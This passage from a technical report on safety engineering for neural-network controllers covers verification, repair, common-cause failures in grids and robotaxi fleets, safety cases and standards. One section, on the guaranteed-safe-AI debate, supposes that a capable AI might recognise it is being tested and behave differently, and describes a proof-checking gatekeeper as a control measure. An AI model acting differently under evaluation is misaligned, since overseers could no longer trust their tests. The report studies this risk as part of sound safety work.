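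The team measured the network's errors on simulated images and asked how large they could be before the aircraft might leave the runway within 20 seconds. They set bounds on the errors and assumed that the errors would always take the worst possible values within them. With bounds wide enough to cover 99.68% of the observed errors, they proved that an aircraft starting from the centre line would stay on the runway for that long, and each calculation took two seconds or less. With slightly wider bounds, the proof failed for the original steering formula but succeeded for other settings of the formula that the team found.

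The remaining 0.32% would give a 20-second run a 6% chance of including at least one error outside the bounds, if the camera took one image a second and the errors were independent. The proof would then no longer apply, though the error would not necessarily cause an accident. Fog or a wet runway could make large errors much more common than they were in the test images.

Lin and colleagues compared proof with random testing on a rover with a conventional controller. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that their calculation identified, because a collision required a particular sequence of errors that rarely occurred by chance.

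*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) deals with networks that turn images directly into commands. The method divides a simulated scene into moving parts, such as a cart and the pole it balances, and calculates limits on how each pixel could change as the parts move. It then passes these limits through the network and the plant model. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, calculating the pixel limits took 4 to 26 seconds per time step, depending on the task. The resulting reachable sets were useful for several steps but became looser over time.

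A car's camera has over a hundred times as many pixels, and nobody has a formula that describes every image it could capture on a motorway. For now, it is more practical to bound the car's perception errors and monitor them on the road, although this gives a weaker guarantee.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, the obvious response is to train the network further, but this can introduce new faults elsewhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, change only the commands that lead to trouble. Their method, ReachECO, works on a type of learned controller that divides the possible states into cells and gives one fixed command in each:

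1. Compute reachable sets until one of them could lead to an unsafe state.
2. Look for a different command in the affected cells that keeps the system safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an earlier change, which must keep the system safe for one step longer.
4. Apply the changes and repeat the proof from the first step they affect.

Going back is necessary because the dangerous command may come long before the crash.

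The team tested this on adaptive cruise control, the same task as the following car's. All five controllers failed at first, and after repair all five were proved safe with no time limit. When given only the definition of a collision, the repair method took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells. The controllers' average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. A method that retrained ordinary networks took about half an hour, even though it was given the states from which a collision was unavoidable. Another method, which was not given those states, never produced a controller that was safe in every test.

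These results are strong, but they assume that the car in front drives at constant speed. In the running example, the danger comes from that car braking at 8 m/s², which the proof does not cover. Covering braking would add the lead car's speed as another variable and make many more starting states unsafe.

In a second test, the original controller steered a simulated car around obstacles. It had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the reachable sets showed a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The team could not tell whether the repair had removed a rare danger or only satisfied an overcautious calculation. This hardly matters for so small a change, but a repair that made the car noticeably slower would be harder to justify without knowing whether the danger was real.

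### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports no conflict. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, a few megabytes in total, to imitate the table.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues used these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), one of the first papers to verify networks of practical interest. They wrote ten requirements, such as that one network must advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They proved this requirement and several others, found inputs that violated some of the rest, and ran out of time on a few. The requirements became a standard test with 186 problems, because four are checked on all 45 networks and the other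 six on one network each. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original run times ranged from seconds to days.

The ten requirements did not include avoiding collisions. Each describes a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a series of them and on how both aircraft move. Bak and Tran examined this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They worked backwards in time from collisions to look for positions that seemed safe but could lead to one. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight. They still found cases in which the networks' advice led to a collision.

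The result applies to that early set of networks, not to later versions of ACAS Xu. Still, researchers had spent five years proving properties of these networks without establishing whether the networks prevented collisions. An assessor who is told that a controller is "verified" should therefore ask exactly which requirement was proved and whether the proof covers the plant as well as the network.

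### What a proof leaves out

A closed-loop proof holds only for its plant model, so a car whose controller was proven safe can still crash on ice that the model doesn't include. Models can also be wrong from the start, as grid operators found when solar inverters in the field behaved differently from their models. Even a good model may treat time as a series of steps. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to a model of this kind, and extending them to the continuous motion between steps requires additional error bounds.

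The deployed chip may not compute exactly what the verifier analysed. Suppose it stores accelerations between −8 and 4 m/s² as one of 256 values. Rounding can then shift a command by up to 0.024 m/s², enough to break a limit that the proof met by only 0.01 m/s². Rounding inside the network adds more error. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 found that the same input could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, breaking a requirement on one machine and meeting it on another. When they allowed for a difference of one millionth, they counted 20 of CORA's answers as wrong, up from 2. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired avoid this problem because each is a digital circuit that the verifier can represent exactly.

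The proof also assumes a response time. When a busy processor responds later than that, the car needs a longer gap, and the proof does not apply.

The specification can also be wrong or incomplete, as in Waymo's closed-lane incidents, and the verifier may contain a bug. Some verifiers can now output a proof for a separate, simpler program to check, and the organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require this eventually.

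Engineers can include some of these uncertainties in the proof. They can prove safety for any braking between 5 and 7 m/s², instead of exactly 6, and for any delay up to 0.3 seconds. Each range makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder, so the ranges cannot cover everything. A runtime monitor then has to check that the car stays within them.

None of the accidents in the earlier sections involved a formally verified network, and no field failure of a verified neural network controller appears to be publicly known. This is weak evidence of safety, because few such controllers seem to be in service. Nearly all the examples above are simulations.

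### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this approach to much more capable AI systems. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven limit on the probability of serious harm. They describe three components, which correspond to those of a closed-loop proof. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check.

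The main argument for proof is that testing shows only how a system behaved in the tests. A capable system might behave differently in situations nobody tried, or might recognise that it is being tested. A proof does not depend on the system's cooperation. It can also be much easier to check than to find, so people could let an untrusted AI write the proof and check it with a small, trusted program.

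Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its director. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only when there is a proof that the action meets the specification. Suggested uses included balancing an electricity grid. The design resembles the Simplex architecture but has a far more general world model.

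Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof. For example, predicting whether a new molecule will harm people would require an accurate model of the human body. It is also hard to measure the present state of the world precisely enough and to check that the installed hardware still matches what the proof describes.

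Supporters reply that a model need not be exact. It can include its own uncertainty and assign probabilities to several possible explanations, and cautious limits can be useful even when they are loose. Engineers already model brakes and wind this way, but it works because they know roughly how wrong their models can be. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a system that acts by persuading people or writing software, and a guarantee of "less than one in a million" would be only as reliable as the model behind it.

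Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which weakens the objection that the proofs would take too much human labour. ARIA has also shifted its programme from developing specialised AI models towards tools for writing specifications and proofs. Neither change provides an accurate world model. Progress on world models has been slower, even for simple machines, and Kresse and colleagues still describe extending their method to plants with more variables as the most important challenge.

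The proposal is therefore most convincing for controllers like those in this report, where the plant obeys known physics, the list of unacceptable outcomes is short, and a fallback can take over when no proof is available. A grid operator could use a gatekeeper to check a proposed battery schedule against line limits and reserves long before anyone could prove that an AI adviser's answer to an open-ended question is safe.

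## Preventing many controllers from failing together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share a trigger, a design or a service. For example, a thousand cars might lose the same server at the same moment, and a proof that one car is safe does not cover that case.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a fleet of 1,000 cars drives day and night. Each car stops in traffic once in 1,000 hours because of a fault of its own, and staff take half an hour to clear it. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten cars are stopped at any given moment is less than one in a billion. If every car also depends on a server that fails once a year, all 1,000 cars stop together once a year. Each car's rate of stops rises by only 11%, so a regulator who looks at stops per car would hardly notice the change.

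Fallbacks can make simultaneous failures worse. Hundreds of cars that stop in their lanes at once can block a city, even though one stopped car causes only a short delay. The best-documented cases come from power grids and involved conventional automation with no learned components.

### Solar plants that misread a short circuit

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused 15 short circuits on major power lines. Protection relays cleared all of them normally. But after one at 11:45, which lasted about 40 milliseconds, solar plants producing 1,178 MW stopped feeding the grid, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The plants' inverters, a type of power converter, had reacted to the short circuit, although it had not cut off any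 of the plants. The event involved 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018).

About 700 MW of the loss came from a measuring error. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, so the inverters calculated a frequency of 57 Hz or less, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or less.

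In a simplified meter, a distortion of less than half a millisecond can cause this. Suppose the meter times half a wave, which takes 8.33 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 8.77 at 57 Hz. If a short circuit delays the end of one half-wave by 0.44 milliseconds, the meter reads 57 Hz on a healthy grid. If the meter instead averages over ten full waves, the same delay produces a reading of 59.84 Hz. The averaging takes a sixth of a second, which is fast enough because the frequency of a large grid normally takes several seconds to fall by 3 Hz.

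NERC traced the setting partly to its own standard, which listed an instantaneous trip at 57 Hz. Many manufacturers thought this meant that an inverter must disconnect at that frequency, but NERC meant only that it may. Buying from several manufacturers gives little protection if most of them interpret an ambiguous standard the same way.

Most of the remaining loss, about 450 MW, came from inverters that paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal. They stayed connected but took about two minutes to return to their earlier output.

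Only four of the day's 15 short circuits caused any loss of solar power, so a single test could easily have missed the fault. Once the local utility and grid operator knew what to look for, they counted eleven such events by May 2017. The manufacturers agreed to add a delay before disconnection, and NERC recommended that inverters that pause should start restoring output within five seconds. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* reports that NERC then sent plant owners an alert about the settings. A later version of the standard states that the area outside the no-trip zone is not a must-trip zone.

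### Models that missed the Odessa failures

These corrections did not prevent similar failures in Texas. On 9 May 2021, a normally cleared fault near Odessa cut solar output by over 1,100 MW, at plants up to 200 miles away, according to NERC's *May June 2021 Odessa Disturbance*. NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance* describes a nearly identical event at the same location on 4 June 2022. According to NERC's *Quick Reference Guide*, the grid lost 2,555 MW this time. About 1,710 MW of that was solar, and the rest came from conventional power stations. In each event, more than 60% of the lost solar output came from a single manufacturer's inverters, according to ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator.

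The largest cause in 2021 was that inverters fell out of step with the grid's wave when the fault suddenly shifted the wave's timing. Fixing the frequency error from California, which played only a small part in 2021, had left other shared triggers in place.

Before a plant connects, its owner supplies a computer model that the grid operator uses to study how the plant will respond to faults. The models of the Odessa plants did not reproduce what happened. Such models usually represent the voltage in smoothed form and leave out much of the fast protection inside the inverter, which disconnected many of the plants. A study could therefore show every plant staying connected through a fault that actually disconnected a dozen.

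Correcting a model requires measurements from real faults, and these were often missing. After the 2022 event, only 7 of 14 plants gave ERCOT the high-speed recordings it required. Some plants sent dozens of files without timestamps or descriptions.

In 2025, nine years after Blue Cut, the US energy regulator FERC approved PRC-029, a mandatory standard that requires inverter-based plants to stay connected and keep supplying power during specified disturbances. Developments Today's *New standards follow years of investigation* reports that regulators increasingly see losses like the one at Blue Cut as a problem for the whole grid, rather than a matter of each owner tuning its own equipment. That change matters more than any particular setting, because no single owner could see that plants 200 miles apart would react to the same fault.

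### Protective actions that spread a disturbance

Large consumers can also disconnect together. On 10 July 2024, a faulty line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load then switched to backup power. According to NERC's review, some data centres had systems that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the computers to backup power until someone switched them back by hand.

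The rule makes sense for one building, since repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply. But many buildings counted the same dips and disconnected together, which suddenly left the grid with too much generation. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and operators had to lower the voltage. Nobody else lost power. In September 2025, NERC issued an alert with a non-binding recommendation that utilities study how large loads behave during faults.

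In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, each disconnection made the next one more likely. The voltage on parts of the Spanish grid rose too high, and power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Some had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that affects voltage but does no useful work. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further at the plants that remained. More than 2 GW of generation disconnected in about 20 seconds, and the peninsula's grid collapsed within about half a minute of the first large loss. Restoring Spain's transmission grid took until about four the next morning.

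An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated the blackout. Some plants appear to have disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. The Spanish grid operator and the plant owners still dispute how much each contributed to the blackout. Many renewable plants also kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as Spanish rules required, so they did not respond to the rising voltage. In June 2025, the Spanish regulator changed the rules to let such plants help control voltage.

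Whether a cascade stops depends on how the controllers behave as a group. Suppose ten hypothetical plants on a 400-kilovolt grid disconnect at 436, 437 and so on up to 445 kilovolts, and the voltage reaches 436. If each disconnection raises the voltage by half a kilovolt, only the first plant disconnects, but if each raises it by a full kilovolt, all ten disconnect in turn. Every plant meets its own specification in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not show whether the cascade stops.

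A line of cars can amplify a disturbance. If the leader brakes gently at 2 m/s² and each following car brakes 10% harder than the one in front, the twelfth car behind the leader has to brake at 6.3 m/s². An engineer who checks only one pair of cars would see a small difference in braking and might accept it.

### Waymo's queue for human confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

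The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes during a blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo's driving software is partly learned, but people chose the rule that caused the backlog of confirmation requests. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

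A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars shows how the same rule can work for years and then fail within minutes. Each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, which adds up to 30,000 seconds of work an hour. One person can do 3,600 seconds of work in that time, so about 8 staff are busy on average. A company with 20 staff would seem to have plenty, because random peaks are small when the cars ask independently.

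Now a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes:

1. The cars send 1,000 / 5 = 200 requests a minute.
2. At half a minute per answer, the company needs 100 staff.
3. Its 20 staff can answer 40 requests a minute, so at first the backlog grows by 160 a minute.
4. Growth slows because a waiting car does not ask again. About 500 cars are waiting after five minutes and 700 after ten.
5. Eventually 200 cars are moving and 800 are waiting. The moving cars send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer.

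Each car then waits 20 minutes for an answer, drives for five minutes and stops again. After the power returns and each car goes back to sending one request an hour, the staff still need nearly half an hour to clear the queue.

Hiring 80 more people would prevent this, but they would have little to do for the rest of the year. A company could instead make one decision for a whole area, such as telling every car that the lights there are out and that it can treat them as four-way stops. Waymo took this approach when it updated its software to give cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. Such messages reduce the number of requests, but a wrong one would reach every car at once, so each car should still check the junction for itself.

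The company can also take cars off the road before the queue forms. With 20 staff and a request from each car every five minutes, it can keep only 200 cars moving, but it can park the other 800 so that they don't wait in junctions. Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for Waymo's real fleet.

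The order in which staff answer requests matters too. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Pictures from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If ten cars are stuck behind one, staff should answer the one in front first, but a system that treats each car separately can't identify that car.

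### Baidu's stopped cars in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites media reports of at least 100 affected cars. The police reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars. One passenger spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute trip after his car stopped on an elevated ring road. About half an hour after it stopped, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

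The only official explanation is a preliminary one from the police, who suspect a system fault. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than had a fault in their driving software. In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gave the same account. It added, without naming a source, that the lost connection had triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping on the spot. If this account is correct, every car carried out its fallback as designed, and the fallback caused the blockage.

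Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. Five months later, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. No official findings appear to have been published by late November.

The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, said China had stopped issuing permits for highly automated vehicles, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to new cities. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that some cities were issuing permits again after an industry-wide safety review. The ministry in charge did not comment on either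 report. By October, the carmaker Xpeng had a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

Baidu's own return has been slower. Users could book cars in some outer districts of Wuhan from August. Local authorities said Apollo Go was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, the business site 虎嗅网 reported in late November (*武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？*, 2026).

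On 30 July, China issued a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, effective 1 July 2027. It requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and it sets rules for when and how a car must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. The near-final draft addressed the suspected cause in Wuhan more directly. It allowed remote assistance but did not let a car depend on it for driving, and it required a car that lost its connection to reach a safe stop using its own systems, according to 王's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026).

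### Requirements for the whole population

A specification for one controller cannot prevent these failures by itself. Somebody also has to specify what the whole population of controllers may do, and then work out what that requires of each one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Requirement | Solar plants and data centres | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-through | Stay connected through six voltage dips in 90 seconds | Keep driving through a network loss of up to 10 seconds |
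| Staggered return | Reconnect at a random time within ten minutes | Return to service in groups of 20 |
| Diverse designs | No single design or setting controls more than 500 MW | No software version runs on more than half the fleet |
| Cap on simultaneous failures | No shared trigger disconnects more than the reserve can replace | No more than 20 cars stand in live lanes at once |
| Safe behaviour without the network | Keep regulating voltage from local measurements | Reach a stopping place outside the traffic lanes unaided |
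| Test of mass failure | Replay recorded faults into many real inverters | Cut the connection to many cars at once |

Inverters and data centres disconnect to protect expensive equipment, so requiring them to ride through disturbances risks damaging it. The limits should therefore keep them connected through the disturbances that the grid regularly produces, but still allow them to disconnect when damage is likely. The specification also has to distinguish compulsory disconnections from permitted ones, or manufacturers may confuse the two, which was the mistake behind Blue Cut.

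Reconnection needs as much care as disconnection. Suppose 1,000 units, each drawing 1.5 MW, disconnect together. If each waits exactly five minutes, 1,500 MW of demand returns at once, which has the same effect as losing a large power station. If each unit instead reconnects at a random time within ten minutes, demand rises by only about 2.5 MW a second on average. This works even when the communications network is down, because the units don't need to communicate.

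At Blue Cut, 26 separate developments reacted to one short circuit, so a grid operator deciding how much reserve to hold should count them as one large power station. An operator who plans only for the loss of the biggest plant would hold too little reserve.

The cap on stopped cars is harder to enforce. In signal temporal logic it is simple to write:

G (cars standing in live lanes ≤ 20).

But no car can count the others, and a central system cannot direct them if the network has failed, so the designer has to turn the cap into a requirement that each car can meet alone. If all 1,000 cars lose their connection and at most 20 may block a lane, at least 98% of them must get out of traffic unaided. If only 90% can, the company should run no more than 200 cars. A fallback that is good enough for a small fleet can therefore become unacceptable as the fleet grows.

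Even the 90% figure may be too high if cars are tested one at a time. A car tested alone will find the lay-by free, but ten cars that lose contact on the same stretch of road may compete for three spaces. Smith also argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard that excludes merely pausing in a live lane.

When the connection fails, nobody can supervise the car or help its passengers, so stopping at once may be best on a quiet street. On an elevated ring road, driving a short way to an exit or a wide shoulder is usually safer. The car should choose between these options using its own map and sensors.

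Diversity adds work, because engineers have to verify and maintain each design separately. It may not reduce the average number of cars that fail. If a fleet is split evenly between two equally reliable software versions that fail independently, a software failure is about twice as likely in any given year as with one version, but it stops half as many cars. Diversity is still worthwhile when harm grows faster than the number of cars stopped, as it does once they block every route an ambulance could take. The benefit disappears if both versions rely on the same map server or implement the same rule incorrectly.

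Tests have to reproduce the event that could make many controllers fail together. For inverters, engineers can play recorded voltage waves from real faults into the actual hardware, which would expose fast-acting protections that the simulation models omit. For a fleet of self-driving cars, they can first simulate every car losing its connection during the evening rush, then disconnect a few dozen real cars on closed roads. They should also send the remote staff more requests than they can handle, restore the service, and measure how long the queue takes to clear.

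## Deciding whether to deploy the controller and keep it running

Before the car goes on sale, someone has to judge whether its specification, monitor, shield, fallback and proofs together make it safe enough. They usually set out that judgement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A safety case for the following car

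A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It includes an argument for why the smaller claims together imply the larger one, and it must list the assumptions behind every proof and test.

For the following car, the main claim might be that the controller causes a serious collision less than once in 10 million hours on ice-free motorways at up to 30 metres per second. The table shows part of the case for this claim, with invented evidence.

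| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Check in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shield always leaves room to stop | Proof for every permitted starting state | The car can brake at 6 m/s² and responds within 0.1 s | Monitor compares commanded and actual braking |
| The radar overstates the gap by at most half a metre | 2,000 hours of comparison with a laser reference | Rain and dirt are no worse than in the tests | Comparison with the camera |
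| If the radar fails, the fallback stops the car | 300 handovers on a test track | The fallback has its own sensor and power supply | Self-test before every trip |
| A network outage does not block roads | 50 cars disconnected at once | Enough stopping places are free | Limit on fleet size |

An assessor can learn most from the column of assumptions. If engineers measured braking on a dry track with new tyres, the first proof does not cover worn tyres in the rain. A car that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs a gap of 38 metres instead of 22.8, so the company has to lengthen the gap, lower the speed or exclude wet roads.

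The assessor should also look for missing claims. The table has no claim about braking for objects that are not there, so a car could satisfy every row and still cause rear-end collisions.

Companies usually write their own safety cases, and people who already believe a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports their belief. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the fatal hazard. One remedy is to pay an independent team to argue that the system is unsafe.

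### What testing alone can prove

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

To support the claim of less than one failure in 10 million hours, the car needs 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would take 3.4 years. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours driven, and the test takes 5.4 years.

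A software change may restart the count, because the earlier hours were driven with a different controller. If the company updates the software every month, the 1,000 cars collect 730,000 hours with each version, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 240,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads in service and that somebody notices every failure.

Engineers can reduce the hours of testing needed by testing each layer separately. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the shield misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the shield's misses are independent of the network's errors, a dangerous command gets past the shield once in 10 million hours. Engineers can show both rates with only 3,000 hours of driving in which the network gives no dangerous command and a simulation in which the shield stops all 30,000 dangerous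 commands it receives.

As with the fallback, shared causes of failure can make this calculation wrong. If they let 1% of the network's dangerous commands get past the shield, the combined rate is about one in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the target. An assessor should therefore spend more effort examining what the two layers share than adding test hours to either.

### Finding failures before release

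Simulation lets engineers repeat rare events many times. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once in 10,000 hours of motorway driving. If the car completes 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a collision, the chance of a collision in each is below 1 in 10,000, so cut-ins would cause fewer than one collision in 100 million hours. The result depends on how well the simulator represents tyres, sensors and other drivers, and on the estimate of how often cut-ins happen.

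If collisions need an unusual combination of events, random simulation may never produce one. A search for failing cases looks for them deliberately:

1. Simulate a cut-in and compute the specification's robustness value.
2. Change the other car's speed, distance or braking slightly and simulate again.
3. Keep the change if the robustness value fell.
4. Repeat until the value is negative, which means the car has failed, or the time runs out.

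A search of this kind is good at finding faults, but it cannot show how common they are, because it selects for bad cases. Finding no faults is also weaker evidence than a proof that none exist.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the car's real computer to a simulated car and road. They can reveal delays that a pure software simulation leaves out. Suppose the computer normally responds in 0.1 seconds but takes 0.25 when it is also saving a video. The minimum gap then rises to 28.8 metres, so the 25 metres in the specification is no longer enough.

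Engineers can also run a new version in shadow mode on real roads and study every moment when its output differs from that of the version driving the car. Only the first seconds of a difference are informative, because the old version controls where the car goes next.

A staged release puts the controller in a few vehicles first, so that a frequent fault does little harm before anyone finds it. Ten cars driving 100 hours each can rule out faults that occur more than about three times in 1,000 hours, but can miss rarer ones. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks to the school-bus fault described below. At that rate, 5% of the fleet would have produced fewer than 0.1 citations in a week. Citations undercount events, but testing with real buses would still have been a better way to look for this fault.

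### What the robotaxi crash statistics show

Waymo has the largest record of a driverless system in service. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
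| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

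The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Such a small count could be partly due to chance, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, is 85% below the benchmark.

An independent comparison also favours Waymo, by a smaller margin. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 incidents involving driverless-capable vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. About 22% possibly qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

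That result comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across whole urban areas and did not adjust for which parts of those areas Waymo's cars drove in. If the cars spent more of their time on busy central streets than human drivers did, the study may understate Waymo's advantage.

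The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. The cars also did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles they drive.

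The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the period they studied. By the 3/n rule, no deaths in 50 million miles shows only that the rate is below 6 per 100 million miles. The US average is a little over 1.

These statistics are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than average drivers on city streets. They do not extend to other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. They also combine many software versions and leave out dangerous acts that do not end in a crash, such as driving into a closed lane or past a school bus. Waymo says that it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is "safe enough", and uses crash data afterwards to check that process.

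### What standards and laws require

Most safety standards predate learned controllers, and the newer documents accept them under conditions.

| Document | Status | Position on learned components |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, for industrial safety systems | 2010 edition | Advises against AI for correcting faults, except at the lowest of four safety levels |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | Technical report, January 2024, with no binding requirements | Classifies AI by its role in safety and by how well existing methods can assess it |
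| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Accepts AI if the maker can justify its data, training and testing |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Third edition, March 2023, voluntary | Accepts AI and requires a safety case |
| Concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator | Issue 2, March 2024, guidance | Covers models that assist people or work with them and that stop learning before approval |
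| UN rules on automated driving | Draft approved by a working party in January 2026 and sent forward for a vote in June | Require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests and reports from service |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, applying in stages | Allows AI in critical infrastructure, with risk management, logs and human oversight |

IEC 61508 sets target failure rates for each safety integrity level. The car's target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours is roughly the threshold for the second-highest level. The standard's software development requirements are difficult to meet for a learned component, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a network. The simplest solution is to give the safety function to a conventional shield and fallback. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a category for this arrangement, in which the AI is outside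 the safety function and cannot interfere with it. The follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements that TR 5469 lacks.

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 go further and allow the safety argument to rest partly on the learned part. This is necessary for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, which no conventional program does well enough. Neither document sets a minimum level of vehicle safety, so two companies can follow the same one and reach different levels of safety.

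EASA's guidance is narrower, leaving the most autonomous systems and reinforcement learning for later. A controller trained like the tokamak networks would therefore have no clear route to approval under it. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications.

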